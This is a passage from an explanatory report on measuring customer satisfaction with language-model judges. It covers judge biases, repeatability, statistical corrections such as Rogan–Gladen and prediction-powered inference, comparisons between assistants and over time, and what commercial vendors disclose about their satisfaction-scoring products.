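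A judge that favours the first answer about as often as the second has no overall lean, but it can still reverse many individual verdicts when the answers are swapped. In the same study, the typical judge reversed 9% of its verdicts after a swap on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark. GPT-4o-mini reversed 13% on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench.

Awuni and colleagues' older judges reversed 55% of their verdicts when the two answers swapped positions, and the Gemma judge reversed 79%. A judge choosing at random would reverse half, so a higher figure means the judge is choosing by position.

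The standard remedy for position bias, which Zheng and colleagues used on MT-Bench, is to count only verdicts that stay the same when the two answers are swapped. This doubles the number of judge calls, and a judge that reverses half its verdicts gives usable results for only half the pairs. Soumik combined the two orders with a detailed rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with people's votes on MT-Bench rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not statistically significant.

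### Wording, language and repeated runs

Changing the prompt mostly affects close cases. When Ansari and colleagues removed the five criteria from their prompt, the judges still preferred the same answer in 91.5% of pairs and chose the same best answer out of eight in 87.1% of cases, but they produced the same complete ranking in only 16.1%. A satisfaction rate is sensitive to small changes in scoring when many answers score near the cut-off. A company that rewords its prompt should therefore have the judge score a sample of old conversations with both versions.

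The language of an answer can also bias a judge. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) tested M-Prometheus-14B, a small open judge, on pairs with a wrong answer in English and a correct one in Chinese. The judge favoured the wrong answer more than it did when both answers were in English, even after the researchers allowed for how predictable the text was. The study covers only direct comparisons, so it doesn't show how much a satisfaction rate would differ between languages. A company that serves customers in several languages needs human labels in each of them.

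Researchers measure a judge's repeatability by having it score the same cases again. Norman and colleagues did this with 16 judges at temperature 0 (temperature is a setting that controls randomness). Test-retest reliability, where 1 means identical verdicts, averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. Norman and colleagues also cite earlier work in which judges repeated over 95% of their verdicts at temperature 0 but as few as 70% at temperature 1.

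Bodhwani and colleagues scored 48 customer-service conversations three times at temperature 0.7. The intraclass correlation was 0.87, so about 87% of the variation in scores came from differences between conversations and the rest from differences between runs. A GPT judge's rankings of assistants were less stable, with an average correlation of 0.74 between pairs of its five runs and a lowest of 0.52.

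Random variation between runs has little effect on a rate based on thousands of conversations, and averaging several runs reduces that effect further. A bigger risk is a change in the model. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update hosted models without announcing it. A company can detect such a change by having the judge score the same set of conversations every month.

### Estimating several biases at once

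Real answers differ in length, style and author all at once, so a company can't always test one bias at a time. In *Skewed Score* (2025), Dubois, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute describe a Bayesian regression that estimates several biases together. *Quantifying Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, describes the same approach.

The data consist of scores from people and judges, with a record of who gave each score, which assistant wrote the answer and how long it was. The method assumes that every score reflects a hidden continuous value:

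hidden value = baseline + grader + assistant + (grader and assistant together) + length effect × length

The "grader" term measures how generous a person or judge is overall, and the "assistant" term measures how good each assistant is. The combined term shows whether a grader favours a particular assistant, as in self-preference. Each grader can have its own length effect, so a company can see whether the judge rewards length more than people do.

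Thresholds turn the hidden value into a score. A value between the third and fourth thresholds, for example, gives a score of 4. The model estimates the thresholds from the data, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5.

The effects add up in log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of an outcome divided by the probability of its opposite. Suppose the probability that people give an answer at least a 4 is 70%, or 0.85 in log-odds. If the judge's general generosity adds 0.8, its probability of giving at least a 4 is 84%. A further 0.4 for self-preference raises this to 89%, and another 0.3 for length raises it to 91%. If the probability for people is 90%, the same generosity raises it only to 95%. The same bias can therefore inflate one company's satisfaction rate much more than another's.

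The method is Bayesian, so it starts with rough assumptions about the size of each effect and updates them with the data. It gives a range of plausible values for each bias, which helps when a company has only about a hundred human scores. It also pools information across graders of the same type, so it can give a reasonable estimate for a person who scored only a few answers.

Dubois and colleagues also use the model to find out why people and judges disagree. In one example, agreement was worse than chance but rose substantially when they removed each grader's overall leniency from the simulated scores, so most of the disagreement came from some graders scoring consistently higher than others. A company could fix that by moving the cut-off, but disagreement about which answers are better would require a different prompt or judge.

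All of the paper's examples use invented data, so they demonstrate the method without measuring any real judge. The method also can't separate effects that always occur together. If only one assistant writes long answers, the method can't distinguish a judge's preference for that assistant from a preference for long answers. Without human scores, it can show that judges differ but not which one is right.

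### When a panel of judges helps

Averaging several judges reduces their random errors but not an error they all share. If every judge scores half a point too high, the average will also be half a point too high. Even when the judges have no bias in common, the benefit depends on how strongly their errors are correlated. The nine judges that Kohli tested were equivalent to only about two independent ones. With the same correlation between their errors, a hundred judges would be equivalent to about 2.5.

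In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Hossain and colleagues found that ten open models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Using different model families, prompt styles or training seeds (the random starting points of training) didn't eliminate the shared errors.

Panels of judges are also too lenient. A majority vote of Jain and colleagues' 14 judges caught only 19% of the invalid feedback, because most individual judges accepted it.

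Judge models can agree on averages but disagree about individual answers. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) had three leading models judge answers from 32 others. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores for individual answers correlated at only 0.72. The paper attributes much of the agreement to a shared rubric and to surface features that all the judges reward.

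Panels reduce self-preference because a judge's preference for its own model family counts for less when judges from other families also vote. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of five families reduced the bias without removing it. The judges' quality mattered more than the diversity of their families, so adding a weak model just because another company made it may not help much. To choose a second judge, a company can take cases that people have already labelled and count how often each candidate is right when the first judge is wrong.

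## Correcting a satisfaction rate for the judge's errors

A company that knows how often its judge errs in each direction can estimate the true satisfaction rate from the judged one. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, and Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a formula for it in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies that formula to judge models and adds a confidence interval. The correction requires human labels, though, and when the judge is weak, those labels alone often give a better estimate than the corrected rate.

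### From the judged rate to the true rate

Let θ be the true share of satisfied users, q1 the judge's sensitivity, q0 its specificity and p the share of cases it calls satisfied. Satisfied users make up θ of the cases, and the judge passes a share q1 of them. Dissatisfied users make up the other 1 − θ, and the judge wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of those. Therefore

p = q1 × θ + (1 − q0) × (1 − θ)

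Collecting the terms that contain θ gives p = (q1 + q0 − 1) × θ + (1 − q0), and solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) ÷ (q1 + q0 − 1)

The formula needs a judge that does better than chance, so that q1 + q0 is greater than 1.

For o4-mini at Trendyol, the figures derived earlier are q1 = 0.8165, q0 = 0.4164 and p = 0.7634, so

θ = (0.7634 + 0.4164 − 1) ÷ (0.8165 + 0.4164 − 1) = 0.1798 ÷ 0.2329 = 0.772

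The corrected rate equals the shoppers' own rate of 77.2%. The two had to match because the error rates came from the same replies, so the example only checks the arithmetic.

The denominator, 0.2329, is the width of the range in which the judged rate can fall. If every shopper were dissatisfied, o4-mini would still pass 58.4% of the replies, and if every shopper were satisfied, it would pass 81.7%. A true rise of 10 points in satisfaction therefore raises the judged rate by only 2.3 points. Dividing by 0.2329 corrects for this, but it also multiplies any error in the judged rate by 4.3.

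The equation also explains why o4-mini's uncorrected rate was so close to the truth. A judge with these error rates overestimates satisfaction when the true rate is below 76.1% and underestimates it when the true rate is above that. Trendyol's true rate happened to be almost exactly 76.1%. If only 60% of shoppers had been satisfied, o4-mini would have reported 72%.

### The interval around a corrected rate

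The usual margin of error for a rate of 76.3% based on 10,000 judged cases is ±0.8 points. That margin covers only the luck of which cases the judge read. Lee and colleagues add the uncertainty in q1 and q0, which a company has to estimate from a calibration set:

variance of θ = [p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0) ÷ m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1) ÷ m1] ÷ (q1 + q0 − 1)²

Here n is the number of judged cases, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of satisfied and dissatisfied cases in the calibration set. Suppose the company has 10,000 judged cases and 200 calibration cases of each kind.

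| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Term in the brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Judged rate | 0.7634 × 0.2366 ÷ 10,000 | 0.000018 |
| Specificity | 0.228² × 0.4164 × 0.5836 ÷ 200 | 0.000063 |
| Sensitivity | 0.772² × 0.8165 × 0.1835 ÷ 200 | 0.000446 |

Before rounding, the terms add up to 0.000528. Dividing by 0.2329², or 0.0542, gives a variance of 0.0097. The standard error is the square root of that, 0.099, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, or ±19 points. The company would have to report a satisfaction rate between 58% and 97%.

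Because the simple interval is unreliable in small samples, Lee and colleagues add a few imaginary cases to each count, half of them successes, and shift the centre slightly. Their published interval runs from 59% to 98% in this example.

If the company had instead picked 400 cases at random, obtained the users' ratings and ignored the judge, the margin would have been 1.96 × √(0.772 × 0.228 ÷ 400), or ±4.1 points. In practice, the company would need about 880 randomly chosen labels to find 200 dissatisfied shoppers, since only 22.8% of shoppers are dissatisfied. Those labels alone, without the judge, would narrow the margin to ±2.8 points.

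More data helps little. Even if the company knew q1 and q0 exactly, 10,000 judged cases would leave a margin of ±3.6 points. With unlimited judged cases, an evenly split calibration set would need about 8,500 labels to match the 400 random ones. Lee and colleagues also propose using a small pilot to choose the split, so that more labels go to the error rate that contributes more uncertainty. Here, that would mean roughly 260 satisfied and 140 dissatisfied cases, which narrows the margin from 19.3 to 17.9 points.

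The correction can give a better estimate than human labels alone if the judge is accurate enough. Lee and colleagues calculate the accuracy needed, assuming equal sensitivity and specificity, unlimited judged cases and a large, randomly chosen calibration set. Both rates must exceed 85% when half the users are satisfied, which is the most favourable case. By the same formula, they must exceed 88% when 77.2% of users are satisfied and 96% when 95% are. None of the judges compared with users' ratings in earlier sections has a specificity close to these levels.

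The intervals do at least seem to contain the true rate as often as they should. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge comparisons from Chatbot Arena, treated visitors' votes as the truth and used a random tenth of them for calibration. Over 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. They were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

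### Adding a human correction to the judge's average

When the calibration cases are a random sample, the Rogan–Gladen formula wastes some of their information. It uses them to estimate the judge's two error rates but ignores the share of them that turned out to be satisfied, which is already a fair estimate of the true rate. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses that share:

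corrected rate = judge's rate on all the other cases + (users' rate − judge's rate, both on the calibration set)

Suppose that 76.5% of users in a random calibration set of 400 were satisfied, while the judge passed 77.5% of the same cases, 1 point too many. If the judge passes 76.3% of the other 10,000 cases, subtracting that point gives a corrected rate of 75.3%. This method is right on average, whatever the cause of the judge's errors.

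The corrected satisfaction rate can still be less precise than one calculated from the human labels alone. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the corrected rate. With o4-mini's error rates, the margin is ±5.2 points, compared with ±4.1 using only the 400 human labels. The margin is wider because the judge and the shopper disagree so often that the difference between their labels varies more than the shopper's labels do.

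The remedy is to give the judge less weight:

corrected rate = users' rate on the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on the other cases − judge's rate on the calibration set)

With λ = 1 this is the plain method, and with λ = 0 the judge has no influence. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow users' ratings. For o4-mini the best λ is about 0.22, so the estimate in the example becomes 76.5 + 0.22 × (76.3 − 77.5) = 76.2%. The margin is then ±4.0 points, slightly narrower than without the judge.

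Chen and colleagues prove that, with satisfied-or-dissatisfied labels and large samples, no other standard method is more precise than this tuned version, while the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the least precise of those that remove the bias. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for Claude Opus 4 against three other models, with GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o-mini as judges and a tenth of the votes as labels. In three of the six tests, the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true win rate. The tuned method's intervals contained it about as often as they should and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the Rogan–Gladen intervals.

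However, each test had only 41 to 49 human labels, and by the usual formula those labels alone would give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. On this evidence, the tuned correction was safe, but there is little evidence that the judges added anything.

### How many labels a judge can save

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's labels and the human ones. With unlimited judged cases, the tuned method needs only 1 − ρ² times as many human labels for the same precision. For satisfied-or-dissatisfied labels,

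ρ² = θ(1 − θ) × (q1 + q0 − 1)² ÷ [p(1 − p)]

For o4-mini, ρ is 0.23 and ρ² is 0.053, so using the judge reduces the number of labels needed by about 5%. The next table applies the formula to judges from earlier sections, using correlations calculated from the published figures.

| Judge | Human labels | ρ | Labels saved | Labels needed to match 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Trendyol shoppers' ratings | 0.23 | 5% | 380 |
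| GPT-5.4 | Fundraising customers' ratings | 0.35 | 12% | 350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | UXBench users' feedback | 0.53 | 28% | 290 |
| GPT-4 with grading notes | Databricks staff's labels | 0.91 | 82% | 70 |

GPT-5.4's correlation is lower than the 0.47 reported earlier because sorting its 1-to-5 scores into two groups loses information. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, the level at which human labels count as about 1.5 times as many. Of these four judges, only the one with grading notes meets that standard, and it had the easier task of checking answers against staff's notes rather than predicting how a customer felt.

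Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (published at the machine-learning conference ICLR) that no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates.

The theorem assumes that human labels and verdicts each take two values and that the labelled cases are a random sample of the population. It applies to unbiased methods that use only the labels and verdicts, without modelling the content of each case. "No more accurate" means that the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% but no higher than the system's true score, which for a satisfaction judge is the share of users the assistant satisfies. The Trendyol case meets this condition, since o4-mini agreed with 72.5% of shoppers and 77.2% were satisfied.

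A small example shows where the limit comes from. If 100 of 1,000 users are dissatisfied and the judge makes 100 mistakes, it saves the most labels when it flags all 100 dissatisfied users and wrongly flags 100 satisfied ones. Half its warnings are false, ρ² is 0.44, and it saves 44% of the labels. The condition for this limit becomes easier to meet as assistants improve. If an assistant satisfies 95% of its users, a judge must agree with them more than 95% of the time to avoid the limit.

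A judge with high agreement may not save any labels. A judge that rated a random 77.2% of Trendyol's replies satisfactory would report the right rate and agree with 65% of shoppers, but to know that the rate was right, the company would need as many labels as it would without the judge.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the best possible savings on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and on MT-Bench. The savings stayed below half except when leading models of the time judged Llama-2-7B, a far weaker model. Letting the judge report probabilities instead of verdicts increased the savings, but they stayed below half when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

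A judge can exceed the limit when judging is much easier than the task. If the judge makes a fraction ε of the mistakes that the assistant makes, each human label can count for up to 2 ÷ ε labels. With grading notes, GPT-4 disagreed with staff on 3.7% of the answers from the Llama version of Databricks' assistant, while 28.1% of those answers were ineffective. The theoretical maximum here is therefore about 15, but the correlation in the table implies a factor of nearly 6.

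A simpler way to use a judge needs no correction formula. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) suggests first using the judge's scores to organise the human sample, then adding a correction only if the benefit justifies it. Trendyol could draw 305 of its 400 cases from replies that o4-mini passed and 95 from replies it failed, in proportion to the judged rate, and then average the users' labels. With binary verdicts and many judged cases, this saves the same 5% as the tuned method.

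### Two companies' corrected estimates

Amazon and Indeed have both used this kind of correction in product decisions. Neither company was estimating satisfaction, but the calculation is the same.

*PRECISE* (Divekar and Majumder, 2026) describes an Amazon shopping application in India where many people type Hindi words in Latin letters. The team planned to have a language model rewrite these searches in English, and had to choose between two versions before the Diwali sale. They measured the share of top results that were relevant. Domain experts spent two hours labelling the results of 100 searches, and Claude 3 Sonnet judged the results of another 8,400. The experts and the judge labelled individual products, but the measure applies to a whole search. PRECISE therefore first combines the judge's probabilities for the products into an expected score for each search, then applies the weighted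 correction with λ = 0.95.

| Estimate of relevance, top four results | Original search | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 human-labelled searches | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Judge alone | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| PRECISE | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

(Amazon shifted the figures to hide the real ones, so only the differences are meaningful.)

The judge alone scored version 2 slightly higher, while PRECISE put version 1 ahead. In an A/B test, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.07% and version 2 by 1.74%. This supports the correction, but the 100 human labels alone had already put version 1 ahead, by a wider margin than PRECISE did. The labels also put version 1 ahead for the top result and the top two, where PRECISE had version 2 ahead by 0.1 or 0.2 points. So the A/B test supports choosing version 1 but doesn't show that the judge was needed to make that choice.

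On a public collection of shopping searches, adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts to 30 human-labelled searches reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50 points, about the same reduction as increasing the number of labelled searches to 48. Another table in the same paper gives a standard error of 4.45 for what appears to be the same set-up, which would mean the verdicts brought no improvement.

Indeed's *Calibrating LLM-Based Population Estimates with Human Validation*, published in August 2026, uses the Rogan–Gladen formula. Indeed, a job site, wanted to know what share of its poor recommendations involving work experience it could fix with information its system could already represent. A high share would favour making better use of that information, while a low one would mean the system first needed new ways to represent job requirements. A language model classified about 4,000 records,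 and people checked about 100.

The model labelled 56.4% as fixable. With a sensitivity of 73.5% and a specificity of 77.8%, the corrected share is (0.564 + 0.778 − 1) ÷ (0.735 + 0.778 − 1), or about 66.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.9% to 85.3%. Indeed went ahead, treating the estimate as a rough guide. If the 100 records were a random sample, the human labels alone would have given a margin of about ±9 points, half the corrected estimate's margin.

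Indeed also simulated judges of different quality on 50,000 records with a true rate of 30%. For a judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity and 1,000 calibration labels split evenly, the variance formula gives a margin of about ±2.6 points, slightly narrower than the margin from 1,000 random human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are both 55%, the margin is about ±33 points.

### When the correction fails

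The formula assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates in the calibration set and in the cases it corrects. Trendyol's data can be used to test what happens when the rates differ, because Türkmen and Keleş report judged and actual satisfaction for several kinds of reply. The last column applies o4-mini's overall error rates to each kind.

| Replies | Users satisfied | Judged satisfactory | "Corrected" rate |
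|---|---|---|---|
| All | 77.2% | 76.3% | 77.2% |
| Short replies | 80.3% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| Long replies | 66.6% | 68.1% | 41.8% |
| Questions about sellers | 64.9% | 70.4% | 51.7% |
| Weakly related source material | 61.1% | 46.3% | −51.8% |

In all four groups, the correction made the estimate worse. A company can tell that something is wrong when a satisfaction rate is negative, but the 51.7% for questions about sellers looks plausible. On those questions, o4-mini's error rates had barely changed, with a sensitivity of 78% instead of 82% and a specificity of 43% instead of 42%. Because the correction divides by only 0.23, these small differences put the result 13 points off.

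A company whose mix of questions changes from month to month can have the same problem with its overall rate. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers, correcting each group's satisfaction rate and then combining the results. Each group then needs enough labels of its own to estimate its error rates.

The judge's error rates can also change when the assistant is updated. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large judge two models' answers to biology exam questions. The denominator q1 + q0 − 1 was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's answers and 0.09 for Gemma 3's, so error rates measured on one model would have been badly wrong for the other. This matters even more when a company compares two assistants.

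Old calibration labels cause a different problem for prediction-powered inference. Suppose true satisfaction at Trendyol fell from 77.2% to 60% while o4-mini's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same. The judged rate would fall to 72.3%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would correctly return 60%, but prediction-powered inference with the old labels would give 73.2%, because it would still add the 0.9 points by which the judged rate was too low before the fall. The tuned version would give 76.3%, because it puts more weight on the old labels. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, warns that drift over time can spoil the correction. With these methods, a company that reports a monthly rate needs a new random sample of human labels every month.

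Before looking at the results, it also needs to decide how many labels to collect. If it keeps adding labels until the interval looks convincing, the usual 95% guarantee no longer holds. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) develops intervals that remain valid when the results are checked repeatedly.

Random samples of users' ratings are hard to get because many of the users a company asks may not respond. If users who leave ratings also express their feelings more openly in the chat, the judge will probably read them more accurately than it reads everyone else, and the measured error rates will be too low. Paying raters to label randomly chosen conversations avoids this problem, but the corrected rate then estimates the raters' judgments rather than the users' own.

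No correction formula can show whether the labels measure the right thing. Bodhwani and colleagues gave lay raters 150 customer-service conversations. The raters were satisfied with 27% of them, while the assistant completed the task in 43%. A judge's corrected satisfaction rate would be near 27% if it were calibrated on the raters' labels and near 43% if it were calibrated on task success. Both corrections would be statistically sound, but neither would measure how many of the customers were satisfied.

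## Comparing reported satisfaction rates

People usually interpret a satisfaction rate by comparing it with another, such as a rival assistant's, last month's, a survey's or another company's. A judge that makes the same kinds of mistakes on both sides will usually still rank the two rates correctly, but the ranking can be wrong if its mistakes differ.

Suppose assistant A truly satisfies 80% of its users and assistant B 75%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.60 on A's conversations. On B's, perhaps because B's bad answers are more fluent, the figures are 0.95 and 0.40. The judged rates are then

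A: 0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 80%

B: 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.60 = 86%

B scores 6 points higher than A, although its true satisfaction rate is 5 points lower. A smaller difference in the judge's error rates would be enough to hide A's lead. For example, if sensitivity were 0.90 for both assistants and specificity were 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B, both would score 80%.

If the error rates were 0.90 and 0.60 for both assistants, A would still have the higher reported rate, but by only 2.5 points. A fair comparison therefore needs the same judge, prompt and cut-off, similar requests, and equal error rates. A company can arrange most of this by giving both assistants the same test questions or assigning customers to them at random, but it needs human labels to check whether the error rates are equal. Even on identical tasks, GAUGE's judge often ranked the worse of two closely matched assistants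 higher.

Companies also compare assistants with human staff, though the two rarely handle similar requests. *How to measure the customer experience as AI scales*, by Intercom (now Fin), gives the company's initial satisfaction targets for its own support as 80% for its assistant and 70% for its staff. Staff usually get the cases the assistant couldn't resolve, so a lower rate for them doesn't mean they give worse support.

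### One calibration set for two assistants

A company could correct each assistant's rate with the Rogan–Gladen formula, but it may have human labels only for A, the assistant it already uses. If it used the judge's error rates on A to correct B's rate, the result would be (0.8625 + 0.60 − 1) ÷ 0.50, or 92.5%, and B's false lead would roughly double, from 6 points to 12.5.

Fiedler measured this effect on exam questions, with Qwen 2.5 as the existing model and Gemma 3 as the challenger. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. On the biology questions, Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's. The table gives Gemma 3's estimated lead in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

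| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for Qwen 2.5 only | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels for both models | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, labels for both | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

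With shared labels, the correction made an already wrong result worse, and the interval did not reveal the error. Mistral Large accepted 99% of Qwen 2.5's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. The shared correction used 99% for both, so it treated many of Gemma 3's correct answers as wrong and estimated Gemma 3's accuracy at 24% instead of 77%. Only the last method ranked the two models correctly, and it overstated the difference between them.

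Fiedler recommends calculating Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1) separately for each system, along with the difference between the two values and its interval. In biology the interval excluded zero, which was a clear warning. There was no such warning in mathematics, where the interval included zero, yet the shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points when the models were practically tied.

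A judge can also estimate the difference between two models correctly when its estimates of both rates are badly wrong. On law questions, Mistral Large rated 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen 2.5's as correct, while the true figures were 33% and 31%. The difference was right because both estimates were 39 percentage points too high, but the errors might not be equal for another pair of models.

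Sharing labels between two assistants saves less work than it seems to, because a company needs labels for both to find out whether sharing is safe.

### This month against last

A monthly satisfaction rate can change because the assistant, the customers' questions or the judge has changed. In November 2025, Intercom's *More context, more confidence* announced a new version of the CX Score. The new version added criteria such as criticism of the product or of company policy, and it scored more of the short conversations that the old version had skipped. Intercom told customers to expect a "one time shift" in their scores that did not mean their support had got worse.

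In a forum post, *Improvements to CX score calculation* (2026), one customer reported that their average fell from 91.7% before November to about 65% afterwards. After speaking to an Intercom representative, the customer explained that a score of 3 had previously counted as positive but now counted only in the total. The announcement doesn't mention a new cut-off, so this detail rests on the customer's account. If that account is right, the new criteria, wider coverage and new cut-off all affected the rate at about the same time, so the customer can't tell whether support also changed.

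As with a reworded prompt, the remedy is to have both versions of the judge score the same conversations. If the new judge gives October's conversations 66% and December's 65%, nearly all of the drop from 91.7% comes from the change of judge. Intercom's *CX Scores* describes scoring conversations with both models before the release, so the company had the material for this comparison.

*AI CSAT (Customer Satisfaction)*, from the business phone company Dialpad, discloses more about past changes. It lists the dates on which a new algorithm or new kinds of call may have shifted Dialpad customers' scores. One change, in August 2022, replaced three labels with a scale from 1 to 5. The satisfaction rate previously excluded neutral calls, but a 3 now counts as not satisfied, which can lower the rate.

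Other changes are easier to miss. Cisco retrains its Auto CSAT models every 30 days on the previous 180 days of data, so consecutive months may come from different models. ServiceNow, which makes software for IT, personnel and customer-service departments, has a tool that can evaluate old conversations in batches. According to ServiceNow's *Evaluation metrics and calculations*, its trend charts count these conversations on the date of evaluation, not the date of the chat. Evaluating last winter's conversations now could therefore change this month's average.

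The mix of questions affects the overall satisfaction rate even if the judge stays the same. Suppose 90% of customers with delivery questions are satisfied and 60% of those asking for refunds are. If refunds rise from 20% to 40% of conversations, the overall rate falls from 84% to 78% without any change in the assistant. A company can check for this by calculating a rate for each type of question and combining them in the same proportions every month.

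### Judged rate against survey

In the consumer-goods study by Hong and Potteiger, only 537 of 8,880 contacts (6%) had a customer rating. If 90% of the customers who answered such a survey were satisfied, the share among all customers could in principle be anywhere from 5% to 99%, because the others either weren't asked or didn't answer.

Hong and Potteiger compare "a full-census 2.91 against the surveyed 3.62" on a scale from 1 to 5. Both figures are averages of GPT-4.1's predictions, although the wording suggests that 3.62 is the average survey rating. The 3.62 is for the 537 contacts with a rating, and the 2.91 is for the 8,343 without one. Across all contacts, the average would be about 2.95.

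A company can split the gap between a judge's result and a survey's into two parts:

judged result for everyone − survey result = (judged result for everyone − judged result for respondents) + (judged result for respondents − survey result)

The last bracket is the judge's average error on customers who answered. The company can measure this error, and it was close to zero here. The first bracket, about −0.67 points, reflects a real difference between customers who answered and those who didn't only if the judge's average error is the same for both groups.

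That may not be true, because GPT-4.1 often gave low scores to customers who were content to have an unsolved problem passed on. If more of the unrated contacts ended this way, the judge would have underrated them more. Also, at least 432 of the 537 rated contacts were chats with an automated assistant, while the unrated ones include an unreported number of phone calls. If the judge scored phone calls lower, some of the gap comes from the difference between calls and chats rather than from who answers surveys. Comparing only the chats in each group would help to settle this.

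Hong and Potteiger consider the direction of the gap certain. The judge also scored the unrated contacts lower for the agent's handling (3.42 against 4.00) and higher for customer effort (3.00 against 2.43). This is weak support, because GPT-4.1's scores on different measures are closely correlated. Still, judge error could explain the whole gap only if the judge underrated these customers' satisfaction by about 0.7 points on average, and its average error on the rated chats was almost zero. The customers who didn't answer were probably less satisfied, but nobody knows by how much.

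A company could check the judge's scores for customers who ignored the survey by asking a random sample of them again, by phone or with a small reward, and comparing their ratings with the scores. Some would still refuse, but the remaining uncertainty would be much smaller.

### What the commercial products disclose

ServiceNow's *Exploring Conversation Insights* promotes predicted satisfaction scores as a way to help eliminate survey bias. Scoring every conversation removes the bias that arises when only some users answer a survey, but it introduces the judging model's errors, so buyers need to know how the vendor checked the scores. The performance figures below come from the companies themselves.

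| Product | What it scores | Human labels behind it | Performance stated | Missing from these documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fin's CX Score | Chats and emails | Support professionals' reviews | F-score above 0.8 required for release | Agreement with customers' ratings; error rates |
| ServiceNow's inferred CSAT | Chats | In-house experts' labels | 75% accuracy in English, 67% in Japanese | What counts as correct; size of the test |
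| Cisco's Auto CSAT | Phone calls in English | The buyer's own customer surveys | Within 1 point of the survey score | How often the score is exactly right; error rates |
| Dialpad's AI CSAT | Phone calls in English | The buyer's customer surveys, where available | 87% accuracy | What counts as correct; share of satisfied customers in the test |

Intercom had support professionals review thousands of conversations for CX Score's test set, with two reviewers per conversation where possible, but it doesn't report how well the reviewers agreed.

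Intercom also designed the model to default to neutral when the evidence is weak. Only a 4 or 5 counts as positive, so a customer who gets an answer and leaves without replying can lower the rate. The customer in the forum complained about this kind of conversation.

ServiceNow's *Inferred CSAT & Factors LLM* identifies its judge as a version of Mistral-7B, a small open model, trained further on labelled conversations. This is more than the other vendors disclose about their models. But the reported 75% accuracy could mean that the model predicted the exact score or only whether the customer was satisfied, and the second would be much less impressive if most customers were satisfied. ServiceNow lists other measures it used, including the F-score, but doesn't give the results.

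ServiceNow warns that the model will probably copy a customer's survey score if it remains in the transcript. A buyer who forgot to remove the scores before a test would see excellent agreement between the model's ratings and the survey, but would not learn how well the model rates conversations without a survey. ServiceNow's *Conversation Insights* does not guarantee that the product suits a buyer's use case and makes the buyer responsible for testing.

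ServiceNow's evaluation tool defines "user satisfaction" differently, as a weighted average of eight scores, including truthfulness and conciseness. The tool corrects this average by adding the average gap between human and automatic scores over the past six months, but ServiceNow uses the automatic score wherever a person hasn't given one. This can make the correction much too small. If a person would have scored all eight qualities one point lower but scored only one of them, the recorded gap is an eighth of a point (with equal weights).

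For Auto CSAT, Cisco trains a separate model on each buyer's surveys to predict the customer's rating. The model needs at least 250 survey responses, ideally spread evenly across the scale. Because real ratings are rarely spread evenly, a model trained on an even sample may predict low scores too often unless Cisco adjusts for this.

Cisco expects most predictions to match the survey exactly and the rest to be within one point. That would be much more accurate than GPT-4.1, which missed by two points or more in 22% of the consumer-goods chats, though those chats came from a different service. Even a one-point error can turn a satisfied 4 into a dissatisfied 3. Buyers can check Cisco's estimate by comparing the model's predictions with their own survey responses, preferably ones it wasn't trained on.

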